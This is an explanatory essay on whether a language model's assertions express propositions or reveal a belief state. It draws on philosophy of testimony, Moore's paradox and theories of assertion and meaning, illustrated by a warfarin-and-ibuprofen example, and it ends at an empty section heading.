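# Whether a language model's assertions reveal propositional content or a particular agent's belief state

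## Two senses of "belief" and how a language model produces an assertion

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large body of human writing. Much of the output consists of assertions, or declarative sentences, about medicine, law, history and, occasionally, the models themselves. A reader can treat an assertion as a proposition, which is true or false regardless of who puts it forward, and weigh the reasons for and against it. The same assertion can also be read as a sign of a belief state, meaning a condition of one particular system that led it to write the sentence and will lead it to do other things as well. English uses the word "belief" for both the proposition and the state, so research on what language models believe is ambiguous in the same way.

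Suppose a man with a headache asks a model whether he can take ibuprofen, and mentions that he is on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The model tells him that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin.

Some questions about this reply concern only the proposition: whether it is true, what supports it, and what follows from it. It is true, because ibuprofen makes blood platelets less sticky and can damage the stomach lining, and warfarin makes any bleeding that starts there harder to stop. It follows that the man should probably take something else, and ask a pharmacist what. We can answer these questions without knowing anything about the model, and the answers would be the same if the sentence had appeared in a leaflet.

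Other questions concern who or what is in a belief state, when the state began, what caused it, and what else it makes that system do. Suppose the man then asks for a packing list for a week's walking, including a first-aid kit. If the earlier reply came from a state that persists and guides what the model writes, the list should leave out ibuprofen or include it with a warning. If the list includes ibuprofen without a warning, that doesn't make the earlier sentence less true, but it weakens the case for a belief state behind it.

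Answering either set of questions may not settle the other. A ten-line script that prints the ibuprofen sentence whenever someone types "warfarin" outputs a true proposition, but hardly anyone would say the script believes it. A person who privately thinks the warning is nonsense may recite it because their job requires it.

### Content and state in philosophy

Philosophers usually describe belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state of taking some stance towards a proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), one can report any such state in the form "S A that P", where S is the individual, A the attitude and P a sentence that expresses the proposition. One person may fear what another hopes, and P stays the same. The entry also notes the double use of the word. In one way of speaking the belief is the fact or proposition represented, or the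 stored token of it; in another it is the state of having that representation stored. Its example is Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, and then tells a ten-year-old daughter while the two watch a video about molluscs. What Kai says is a piece of zoology. That Kai has it in memory is a fact about Kai, and it helps to explain why the remark came out at that moment. (What a system needs in order to have beliefs at all is a further dispute.)

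The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the separation its classic form. In January 1914, Philip Jourdain asked him whether he now regarded assertion as merely psychological. In his draft reply, which van der Schaar (2018) translates in *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent*, Frege grants that judging "is certainly an inner mental process" but insists that whether something is true does not depend on the knowing agent. Frege called what a declarative sentence expresses a Thought. The name can mislead, because a Thought does not belong to any particular mind. Two people who accept Pythagoras' theorem accept the same Thought, though their acts of accepting it are separate. So a model's sentence about ibuprofen can express exactly the same Thought as a pharmacist's sentence, but this does not show whether anything in the model resembles the pharmacist's judging.

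Van der Schaar further distinguishes two ways of looking at judging. From the outside, "John judges that snow is white" describes an event in the world, of the kind psychology studies. It can be written as a relation, Jab, where *a* is John and *b* is the thought that snow is white. This description leaves out whether John is right. From the judge's own position, judging is acknowledging something as true. Frege gave this a special sign in his logic, the judgement stroke, which shows that the writer has made a judgement and does not describe anyone as making one. Jab is useful for discussing language models because it separates the judge from the thought judged. For the ibuprofen reply, *b* is easy to identify, but it is much less clear what *a* should be.

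In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars distinguishes two sources of an utterance's credibility. An utterance of "2 + 2 = 4" is credible because of the type of sentence it is, no matter who says it, while the credibility of "This is red" depends on how and in what circumstances the utterance came about. People often trust a language model in the second way. Someone who has checked many of a model's answers about drug interactions and found nearly all of them correct has a decent reason to accept the next one, just as one has reason to accept a good thermometer's reading. This inference from how the output was produced to the truth of its content doesn't require the model to have a belief state.

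For Sellars, reliability of this sort is not enough for knowledge. A report of "This is green" expresses observational knowledge only if it is a reliable sign of something green and the speaker knows that such reports are reliable signs. He held that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and does not describe the state empirically. He was writing about knowledge, which requires more than belief, and people hold many beliefs they could not defend. But his distinction between justifying a claim and describing the state of whoever makes it also applies to models, so even an impeccable justification from a model does not supply a description of the model's state.

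Jonathan Dancy applied the same contrast to action. The man with the headache leaves the ibuprofen in the cupboard because it would raise his risk of bleeding, which is a fact about drugs. Dancy (2004), in *Two Ways of Explaining Actions*, holds that the reasons for which people act are normally features of their situation, not their beliefs about it. For example, I help someone because she is in trouble and nobody else is around. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, his main argument is that it must be possible to act for a good reason, and good reasons are facts that favour an action. If the reasons for which people act were mental states, they could never be among those facts, so nobody would ever act for a good reason.

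Donald Davidson had taught a generation of philosophers the opposite. In his 1963 account, a reason for acting is a pair of mental states, a desire (or other favourable attitude) and a belief, which explain the action by causing it. This explains why the man would have taken ibuprofen if he had not believed it was risky, whatever the facts about platelets. It also easily accommodates cases where the man is mistaken because the warning is false. "His reason was that ibuprofen raises the risk, but it doesn't" sounds close to a contradiction, whereas "he believed that it raises the risk, but it doesn't" sounds ordinary. Dancy's side can handle such cases in several ways, but all are somewhat awkward.

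According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the reason that motivates a person from the reason that explains what the person did. If John punches Peter because Peter betrayed him, the betrayal is John's reason. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, but it is not his reason for punching Peter. With a language model, someone deciding whether to follow its advice needs to know the considerations in favour of that advice, while someone predicting what the model will do next needs to know its belief state, because a state with false content guides behaviour as effectively as one with true content.

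Epistemologists draw a similar distinction. Roughly, propositional justification is a property of propositions and doxastic justification is a property of beliefs (Melis 2018, *The Intertwinement of Propositional and Doxastic Justification*). Silva's *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* distinguishes having justification to believe P from having a justified belief in P. Suppose two nurses have read the clinical evidence on ibuprofen and warfarin. One believes the warning because of that evidence, and the other believes it because she distrusts every painkiller. Both have justification for the proposition, but on the usual view only the first believes it justifiably.

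The nurses differ in the basing relation, the link between a belief and the reasons it rests on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, causal theories hold that a reason must cause the belief in an appropriate way. The usual view is contested. Melis describes a dispute over which kind of justification explains the other, and Silva challenges the demand for basing altogether. Still, the example shows that a good argument reveals little about its author. If a model backs up its warning with a correct paragraph on platelets and the stomach lining, it has shown that the proposition has support, but the paragraph's correctness doesn't establish whether that support helped produce the warning.

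### "Is it so?" and "Do I believe it?"

With people, asking what they believe seems to be a shortcut from content to state. Gareth Evans describes how we answer such questions in a passage that Neta quotes in *The Puzzle of Transparency*. If someone asks whether I think there will be a third world war, I attend to the same outward phenomena as I would if asked whether there will be one. I think about armies and treaties rather than searching my mind for a stored opinion.

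Richard Moran built a theory of self-knowledge on this observation. *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004) explains that, for a person considering his own beliefs, the question "Do I believe that P?" is transparent to the question "Is P true?", meaning that he answers the first in the same way as the second, with no particular reference to himself. This seems like a mistake, because the nurse's state of mind and the effect of ibuprofen on bleeding are different subjects. She could fail to believe that the drug is dangerous when it is, or believe that it is dangerous when it is harmless. It is therefore puzzling how she can be entitled to report her own belief by thinking about what the drug does.

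*Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (Moran, 2004) answers that she is entitled to do so if her reasons for and against P determine what she believes about P. In that case, she makes up her mind by weighing the evidence, and the conclusion she reaches *is* her belief, so she doesn't need to find out separately what she believes. This also explains why such reports are immediate, since she does not infer them from her own behaviour, and why they carry an authority that no one else's opinion about her beliefs has.

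Moran distinguishes two ways of taking a question about one's own mind. A theoretical question ("What is it that I feel about him?") calls for discovering a state that is already there. A deliberative question ("What do I think about the chances of getting there on time?") calls for deciding about the matter in hand. People ordinarily treat "Do you believe it?" as deliberative, but they need not, and sometimes they cannot. A passenger may conclude from the accident statistics that flying is safe but still grip the armrest at every bump. If he wants to know what he really believes, he has to look at himself as an observer would, because the statistics will not settle that question. Moran considers transparency a standard that people meet to varying degrees, not something logic guarantees, and he calls the capacity behind it "partial, fragile, and imperfect". He also grants that most beliefs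 never pass through explicit deliberation.

Moran holds that "I believe it will rain" describes the speaker, although the speaker arrives at that description by considering the world. He rejects the view that the sentence is only a cautious way of saying that it will rain, because a person could then know his own beliefs only from the outside, as he knows other people's. In *Authority and Estrangement*, the book that these two papers discuss, Moran accordingly treats belief as both an empirical psychological fact about a person and that person's commitment to something beyond the self.

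If asked "Do you believe that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin?", the model will very likely answer yes and go on to talk about platelets, because it learned from what people have written and people answer that way. The reply therefore has the form of an avowal, Moran's term for a statement of belief that one reaches by considering the world. But a person is entitled to avow a belief only if those considerations settle it, and we can't tell from the form of the reply whether the model meets this condition. Whatever computation produces the "yes" may also shape the packing list, or the two may be largely unrelated. We assume that a person's avowals and actions are connected until something goes visibly wrong, but for a model someone has to test whether the connection exists.

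### How a language model writes a sentence

A language model consists of a fixed procedure for calculation and a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine what the procedure yields for a given text. The procedure works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

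p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It appends the token to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text as input. A paragraph takes a few hundred draws.

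As an invented example, suppose the text so far ends "In people who take warfarin, ibuprofen" and only three continuations have any appreciable chance: "raises" with a score of 4, "increases" with 3 and "lowers" with 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. At 0.5, "raises" climbs to about 88% and "lowers" drops to 0.2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "raises" approaches 100%.

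These percentages are the probabilities that particular words come next, not the model's credence (its degree of confidence) in the proposition. "Raises" and "increases" express the same Thought in Frege's sense, and they split the probability between them only because English has two verbs with that meaning.

The weights come from training. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, engineers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With the numbers above, the penalty is 0.35 if the page went on with "raises" and 3.35 if it went on with "lowers". The penalty does not depend on whether the page was right. A model can reduce it by learning pharmacology, since many pages are accurate, and can reduce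 it further by learning which sorts of page get pharmacology wrong and how they word it. Pre-training thus prepares one set of weights to continue both a hospital formulary and an unreliable health newsletter, each in its own style.

A model that only continues text makes a poor product, so developers add a second phase called post-training. They train the model on examples of good replies, then have people or automatic graders score its replies and adjust the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This produces the persona, or character the model presents in a conversation, that most users meet, a helpful and well-informed assistant that calls itself "I". This default assistant is one of many personas that the weights can produce. Post-training can favour true statements where graders can recognise them, but it can also favour statements that graders merely like.

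A language model gets everything specific to one conversation from its context window, the text it can take into account at a given moment. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents the user has pasted in, and whatever the model has written so far. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights. If an assistant seems to remember a user from last week, it is usually because the software saved some notes and put them back into the window. Thousands of conversations can run on the same weights at once, each with a different text in its window. An instance is the weights together with one such text.

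By chance alone, a model can assert a sentence in one conversation and deny it in another. With the invented numbers and a temperature of 1, about 35 runs in a thousand would continue with "lowers". This error may lead to others, because the model then generates the next tokens from a context that includes "lowers", and an explanation of why ibuprofen protects warfarin patients may fit that context fairly well.

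Differences in context have a larger effect. One user pastes in a leaflet that calls the combination harmless and asks for an answer from the leaflet alone. Another is writing a novel and asks for a speech by a faith healer who sneers at drug warnings. In both cases the model, with the same weights, may fluently deny what it told the man with the headache an hour before. The denial in the novel belongs to the healer, and the denial from the leaflet may not belong to anyone, so neither shows that the model changed its mind or lied.

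The questions about the state now have several possible answers, where for a human speaker they would normally have one. The system has been in the state since pre-training if the state lies in the weights, but only since the third message if it depends on a document the user pasted in. "What else will the state make the system do?" may refer to the rest of this conversation or to every conversation the model ever has.

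Researchers use many procedures to infer a model's beliefs from its outputs. They ask the model outright, reword the question, offer it bets, or train it to say something false and watch what else changes. Each of these procedures is an elicitation. To interpret the result, researchers must establish whether the output measures the content of what the model wrote or a state that helped produce it. If it measures a state, they must also establish whether that state belongs to the weights, the particular instance, or the character the model is presenting.

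## What an assertion shows about its speaker

Much of what anyone knows about medicine or history comes from other people's statements, which philosophers call testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* roughly describes the basic case as a speaker telling a hearer that something is true. Philosophers disagree about why this gives the hearer a reason to believe it, and in particular about whether the speaker must believe it too. If the speaker must, a user has to settle what a language model believes before learning anything from it. Otherwise, a user could learn a great deal from a model's statements even if they revealed nothing about its own state.

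### Three accounts of learning from a statement

On the traditional account, a statement is evidence of what the speaker believes. Philosophy Now's review of *Learning from Words* calls this the belief view, according to which hearers learn from speakers' beliefs and sentences are only the means of expressing them. Suppose a pharmacist tells a man on warfarin that ibuprofen would raise his risk of bleeding. If he accepts this, he implicitly assumes that she says it because she believes it and that her beliefs about drugs are usually correct. The first assumption is false if she is lying, and the second if she is ignorant about drugs. People dispute whether the first assumption holds when a language model writes the same sentence.

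Moran thinks this leaves out what is special about being told something. His *Getting Told and Being Believed* distinguishes believing the speaker from believing the statement, and holds that a speaker who tells someone something offers a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. A review of his later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example. If I get up from the couch and head for the fridge, obviously to get another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge, whether or not I meant to provide it. If I tell you there is beer in the fridge, I have also freely taken responsibility for the truth of what you now believe, and you can send anyone who challenges you to me.

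Moran holds that whether vouching gives a good reason still depends on the speaker's sincerity and on how well placed the speaker is to know. The reviewer objects that if we use "evidence" and "reason" interchangeably, as many philosophers do, an assurance is also evidence, just of a distinctive kind. That may be right, but Moran's main condition still stands, which is that somebody must have taken responsibility. The pharmacist has done so, but it is much harder to say who has when the sentence comes from a model.

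Jennifer Lackey drops both requirements. In *Learning from Words* (2008), she argues that speaker and hearer both contribute to testimonial knowledge. The speaker must supply a reliable statement but need not believe it, and the hearer must have some reason of their own for trusting it.

### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Lackey's best-known example is Stella, a devoutly Christian teacher of nine- and ten-year-olds. Stella believes in creationism and therefore thinks evolution is false. She also recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she doesn't think her faith gives her the right to teach against it. So she reads up on the subject and prepares a sound lesson. When she tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, the children believe her.

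Knowing something requires believing it, so Stella does not know that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey holds that the children do come to know it. A hearer can therefore come to know something from a speaker who neither knows nor believes it.

Critics have replied that the biologists who wrote Stella's books have the knowledge, and she merely passes it along. This reply works against the original case, but not against one in which Stella finds a fossil on a school trip, identifies it correctly by the methods in her textbook, and tells the class what once lived there. Nobody else has seen the fossil, and she doesn't believe her own account of it. If the children still learn something, they aren't getting it from an earlier believer.

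Stella's sense of duty would lead her to teach the same lesson next year and to another class. The children are therefore not just lucky that she keeps her creationism to herself, and one cannot deny that they know anything on that ground. The statement view needs this kind of stability, and it is reasonable to ask it of a model too.

A model's statements, like Stella's, might be reliable for reasons other than the speaker's believing them. But although Stella doesn't believe in evolution, she has many other beliefs, including that the evidence favours it, and she uses that belief to choose what to say. She couldn't make that choice if she had no beliefs at all. In a model, training has to guide what it says instead.

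*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) gives a condition for training to do this. It argues that a model trained on text "inherits artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The ibuprofen sentence derives from the work of millions of honest pharmacologists, but their honesty supports it only if their corrections also survived the selection of the text and the training. Suppose a journal reports that a drug is safe and retracts the report a year later. A model trained on a hundred newspaper stories about the report and one retraction notice may still repeat that the drug is safe, even if careful people wrote all of those texts. The paper predicts that training preserves the broad statistical features of a practice more consistently than it preserves who said something, where it came from, or what later undermined it.

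Another problem is that a model's statements can change with the documents in its context window or the character it is presenting, whereas Stella would tell any pupil the same thing. A user who wants to rely on the statement view therefore needs evidence that the model is reliable on the kind of question being asked, when it is asked in roughly the same way. For example, a model's good record on drug interactions is not evidence that it is reliable on local bus times.

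Tyler Burge would ask less of the user at the outset. In *Content Preservation* (1993), he defended the Acceptance Principle, which says that a person is entitled to accept something intelligible that is presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, or of something that serves reason, as memory does, and that rational sources are generally a guide to truth. He applied this to machines in a later paper on computer proofs, arguing that a mathematician who reads a theorem off a computer's output need not first establish that the computer has a mind, because the rationality behind the message may be that of the people who built it.

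On this account, the man with the headache may accept what the model tells him by default. But this entitlement lapses when there are grounds for doubt, and the way language models work provides some. Pre-training teaches a model to produce intelligible sentences whether or not they are true, so their intelligibility is weaker evidence of a rational source than it was for a theorem-prover's output in 1998. A user who knows this has reason to go back to checking the model's track record.

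### Moore's paradox and the rules of assertion

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" is a very strange thing to say. G. E. Moore noticed that the strangeness can't come from a contradiction, because both halves may be true together: it often rains without my believing it. Nor is anything wrong when someone else says it about me, or when I say it about myself in the past tense. The trouble appears only when I assert it of myself now. (*Assertion and Belief* (2026) takes the paradox to language models.)

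The usual explanation is that asserting the first half represents me as believing it, and the second half then takes that back. If so, assertion has some built-in tie to belief. Philosophers have tried to describe this tie with a norm, a rule for when it is permissible to assert P. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) lists four candidates: assert P only if P is true, only if you believe it, only if you are justified in believing it, or only if you know it. We can infer quite different things about a speaker depending on which norm they follow.

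| Norm: assert P only if | What follows about a speaker who keeps it | Does Stella keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| P is true | Nothing about any state of the speaker | Yes |
| the speaker believes P | The speaker believes P, which may be false | No |
| the speaker has justification for P | Good support for P is available to the speaker, who may not believe it | Yes |
| the speaker knows P | P is true, and the speaker believes it with justification | No |

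The knowledge norm explains Moore's sentence most neatly. To know that it is raining and that I don't believe it, I would have to know that it is raining. Knowing it entails believing it, which makes the second half false, and nobody can know something false. So I could never properly assert the sentence. The belief norm comes close, because I could follow it only if I believed that it was raining and also wrongly believed that I didn't believe it. The truth and justification norms explain the sentence less well. It can be true, and I might have evidence for both halves, such as a weather report that it is raining and a psychologist's report that I don't believe it.

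Lotteries also favour the knowledge norm. If I hold one ticket in ten million, you have excellent justification for thinking it will lose, but it seems wrong to tell me "your ticket has lost" before the draw is announced, because you don't know that it has. Stella's case counts against the knowledge norm. She breaks both that norm and the belief norm, yet it is hard to see what she has done wrong. Lackey calls this selfless assertion, and takes it to show that a speaker needs only to say what it is reasonable to believe, and to say it because it is reasonable to believe.

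Under any of these norms, a hearer can draw conclusions from someone's assertion of P only by also assuming that the speaker follows the norm. We assume this of people because they were brought up to follow it and face consequences if they are caught breaking it. Graders in post-training may have rewarded a model for true statements and penalised it for false ones, which would make its output fit the truth norm. That output could also fit the knowledge norm, but a grader who checks only whether sentences are true can't tell whether it does.

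### Whether models assert at all

All this assumes that what models produce counts as assertion. According to Marsili's *The definition of assertion* (2024), to assert P, a speaker must explicitly present P as true and thereby take on two responsibilities. The first is accountability, which means that others may criticise the speaker if P turns out to be false. The second is discursive responsibility, which means that the speaker must defend P against a legitimate challenge or take it back. If I say I *guess* that Luca kissed Mara last night, I can answer "Is that true?" by saying I have no idea, but I can't do that so easily if I say flatly that he kissed her.

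When a user challenges a chatbot's claim about ibuprofen, the chatbot will usually defend or withdraw it, so its behaviour fits discursive responsibility fairly well. Accountability is harder to satisfy, and Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that models lack it. They require that an asserter's outputs have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that the outputs exist to be true or informative, and that the people it deals with can sanction it. A purely pre-trained model fails the descriptive requirement because its function is only to produce likely text. Fine-tuning for correctness may supply a descriptive function, but on their view the resulting model still can't be sanctioned.

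Sanction here means loss of credibility, and as Williams and Bayne report the argument, it has three conditions. People must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can track how often a model is right, and training on human ratings makes a model sensitive to those judgements in a way. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so nothing is bad for them. To show that the last condition matters, they describe a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself when enough people complain through a feedback button. People track its accuracy and it responds, but nobody would call its readings assertions.

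Williams and Bayne accept the intuition about the thermometer but explain it differently. The thermometer also can't explain its readings, defend them, or switch between stating, joking and quoting. They suggest that as a device gains these abilities one by one, it becomes less obvious that it asserts nothing. They think assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" has only some of what assertion requires, and they call this proto-assertion. They think chatbots also fall somewhere between asserting and not asserting, though with a different mix of abilities.

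They apply the idea to the standard objections in turn. Chatbots may not fully understand "red", but a blind person also has only a partial grasp of it. Chatbots may lack full beliefs, but experiments on their internal activity suggest something belief-like. Their grasp of other minds is brittle, but so is a two-year-old's. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that asserting, like promising or betting, seems to be something one either does or doesn't do. That is hard to maintain, because children progress from babbling to asserting without any identifiable day on which they start. But a hearer who learns that a model proto-asserts P learns only that some of the usual conditions for assertion hold to some extent, and still has to find out whether belief is one of them.

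A chatbot's assertion might belong to someone other than the chatbot. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for them. The comparison fits a police department that lets an AI system issue its traffic fines and takes responsibility for every one. Williams and Bayne point out that nobody takes responsibility for an ordinary chatbot reply in this way, because no person wrote it or agreed in advance to endorse whatever the chatbot said. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also concludes that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't identify who is responsible, and that responsibility seems best placed with the chatbot itself. This leaves a choice between denying that chatbots speak at all and broadening what we mean by responsibility.

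Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a moral argument that language models don't make assertions. He starts from Paul Grice's view of conversation as a cooperative activity. Cooperative speakers have what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. He argues that respect in a joint activity must be returned, since otherwise one party is taking advantage of the other. If a model had discursive respect for us, we would therefore owe it some, but he argues that we owe it none. Someone who walks off while a friend is talking owes the friend an apology, whereas someone who closes a chatbot's tab owes the chatbot nothing. He concludes that models lack discursive respect and so can't be cooperative speakers. Since he uses "assertion" in a technical sense,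 for the exercise of an ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do, it follows that models don't assert.

Almotahari's argument is weakest in its example of closing the tab on a model. Our feeling that this wrongs nobody might show that models have no respect for us, but it might equally show that a model loses nothing when the tab closes. We can give someone's goal proper weight and find that, in this case, it deserves almost none. Almotahari also exempts young children and pets from the demand for reciprocity, because the adult is their caretaker, and then says that their way of passing on knowledge differs from the paradigm. A defender of model assertion could ask for a similar exemption, but on Almotahari's terms would then have to give up the claim that models assert in the strict sense.

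His concessions matter more to a user. He answers the objection that an accurate model can transmit knowledge without any respect by saying that it would then do so in another way, as a reliable clock or a macaque giving an alarm call does. He adds that his argument is compatible with models having many kinds of beliefs about the world, so even if he is right that models don't assert, that doesn't settle whether they have beliefs.

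Robert Brandom's philosophy of language leads to a similar denial for different reasons. For Brandom, to assert something is to undertake a commitment, and speakers keep score of what each of them is committed to and entitled to. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a model's output prompts its human readers to keep score, but the model keeps no score itself, and only those who take part in mutual assessment can make assertions. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* (2026), draws on the same tradition to argue that a model might refer to the right things and still produce false or unstable propositions, and that commitment and accountability therefore matter more than reference.

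A defender can answer that chatbots do a fair amount of what looks like scorekeeping. They point out when a user has contradicted himself, ask for his evidence, and withdraw their own claims when the evidence goes against them. Whether this is scorekeeping or only resembles it depends on whether the model is bound by what it says, and its short memory is a reason to doubt that it is. The man with the headache can't return next week and hold the model to what it told him unless the software saved the conversation. It is also unclear whether the weights, the instance or the persona would be bound.

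### Borrowed meaning and newly coined names

Every account so far assumes that a model's sentences mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that outputs have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the ibuprofen sentence expresses no proposition on its own, and the man who reads it as English supplies the content.

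Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a word can refer to something even when the machine that produced it has no intentions. In their example, a loose page from a biography blows into a broken photocopier and is copied by accident. The copied word "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet because its causal history runs back to an author who meant it. They call the author's meaning basic and the copy's derivative, and use the distinction to defend bibliotechnism, their name for the view that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.

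An obvious objection to this library view is that models write new sentences, which have no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald answer by building up from simpler programs. A program that picks single words at random from a body of text copies each word, so each word has its meaning. But if it prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is a fluke, like one blown into sand by the wind. A second program swaps the names in an existing sentence for other names. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because its words get their meaning from earlier uses and its structure comes from the existing sentence.

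On this account, language models do something similar with intelligibility, a subtler property than grammar, since a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense. The test is counterfactual: a model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, but would have produced gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish. So a new sentence about ibuprofen can inherit its meaning from human writers even if none of them wrote it. The same process can also produce intelligible sentences that are false.

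Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have just defended. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, grew paranoid, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him. In a sharper version, a model has to draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and describe it with those names. Those parts didn't exist before, so no earlier text could have referred to them. Lederman and Mahowald assume for the sake of argument that models can do this reliably, and say that it needs more testing.

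A defender of the library view has to find human intentions somewhere else, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possible sources. The first is the raters who score a model's replies in post-training, but models without that training seem able to do the task well enough to have the same claim to meaning. The second is the developers, who might have intended whatever the model prints to mean something, as a thermometer's maker intends every reading to indicate a temperature. But then the same model would produce meaningful text if one team built it as a chatbot and meaningless text if another built it to measure sentence probabilities. The third is the user who typed the request, who might intend "Marion Starlight" to name whoever fits the description, but the output would seem just as meaningful if a random process had typed the same request. The fourth is the reader, which they consider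 the best option. But a reader can also understand a sentence that the wind made in sand, so the reader's understanding can't distinguish the model's sentence from the wind's.

One can also keep the library view and say that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. This gives up only a few odd cases, but those cases look as meaningful as the rest.

Crediting the model with an intention to use the name for Robespierre would explain the case more simply and would predict how it answers further questions about Starlight. Under interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and intentions best explain its behaviour as rational, that success would be direct evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs. The size of the increase depends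 on the probabilities they assign. Suppose (the figures are invented) someone gives interpretationism a 20% chance, and thinks that naming tasks raise the probability of model beliefs from 30% to 60% if interpretationism is true and leave it at 10% if it is false. Their overall confidence then rises from 14% to 20%, so a sceptic could accept this evidence and still doubt that models have beliefs.

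### Learning from a model without deciding what it believes

The man with the headache can ignore most of this. On Lackey's account, he needs a reliable statement and some reason to trust it, and the model's good record on drug interactions gives him that reason. Burge's principle gives him a weaker default entitlement, which the same record can strengthen. The library view explains how the sentence can have a meaning he can learn from. Neither Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion nor Almotahari's stops him from relying on the sentence, because he can treat it as he would a thermometer reading even if models don't assert.

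On the belief view, a reader cannot rely on what a model wrote unless he first establishes that the model believes it. On Moran's account, he needs somebody to vouch for the sentence. A hospital that deploys a model and stands behind its drug advice could do so, and the reader would then be relying on the hospital's assurance, whatever the model's state. With a general chatbot that nobody vouches for, he has evidence at best.

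He learns about ibuprofen this way, but he gains no basis for predicting what the model will put in his first-aid kit. The method is also of little help if he asks the model about itself. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people are inconsistent when they accept what models tell them about facts and analysis but dismiss what models say about their own inner states. The statement view partly defends this practice. Anyone can check a model's claims about drugs against the pharmacology and find out how often they are right. To check "I believe that ibuprofen is risky" in the same way, we would need evidence of what the model believes that doesn't depend on its telling us.

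## What would count as a belief state, and whose it would be

We need a test for belief to find out whether a model believes that ibuprofen is risky for people on warfarin without relying on its assertions alone. Some philosophers look for a state inside the model, some for a pattern in what it does and would do, and others ask whether the description that best predicts its behavior includes that belief.

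### Three tests for belief

On the representational view, to believe P is to have an internal state that represents P and combines with other states to produce inferences and actions. In the case of the man with the headache, the model would believe on this view that the combination is risky if something inside it carries that information and helps to produce both the warning and the packing list. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore investigate internal representations and dispositions to act separately. Both are needed, because a state could carry the information without affecting anything the model does.

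On Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, to believe P is roughly to have the dispositions that people associate with believing it: to say so when asked, act accordingly, draw the obvious conclusions, and feel surprised if P turns out to be false. The account doesn't require any particular internal structure. Someone can have some of these dispositions and lack others. A model that gives the warning whenever a user asks but keeps packing the ibuprofen is, on this account, an in-between case, and there is no hidden fact about what it really believes. Because the dispositions include feelings, a model that feels nothing could have only some of them.

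Interpretationists ask which beliefs and desires would best predict the system's behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this test to chatbots. On their proposal, a chatbot wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever the prompt tells it to want. If we assume it believes that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, we can predict that it will leave ibuprofen out of a first-aid kit for someone taking warfarin. If such simple predictions keep coming true, an interpretationist thinks the system has the belief, whatever is going on inside it.

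Critics of tests that consider only behaviour often cite Ned Block's imagined machine, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. It would behave just like a believer, but most people wouldn't say it has beliefs. An interpretationist can correctly answer that nobody could build the table. But models do memorise some of their training text, so it is reasonable to ask whether a model looked up any given answer or worked it out. A single assertion can't pass any of the three tests, because each requires either many outputs from the same system or an examination of how it produced them.

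### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

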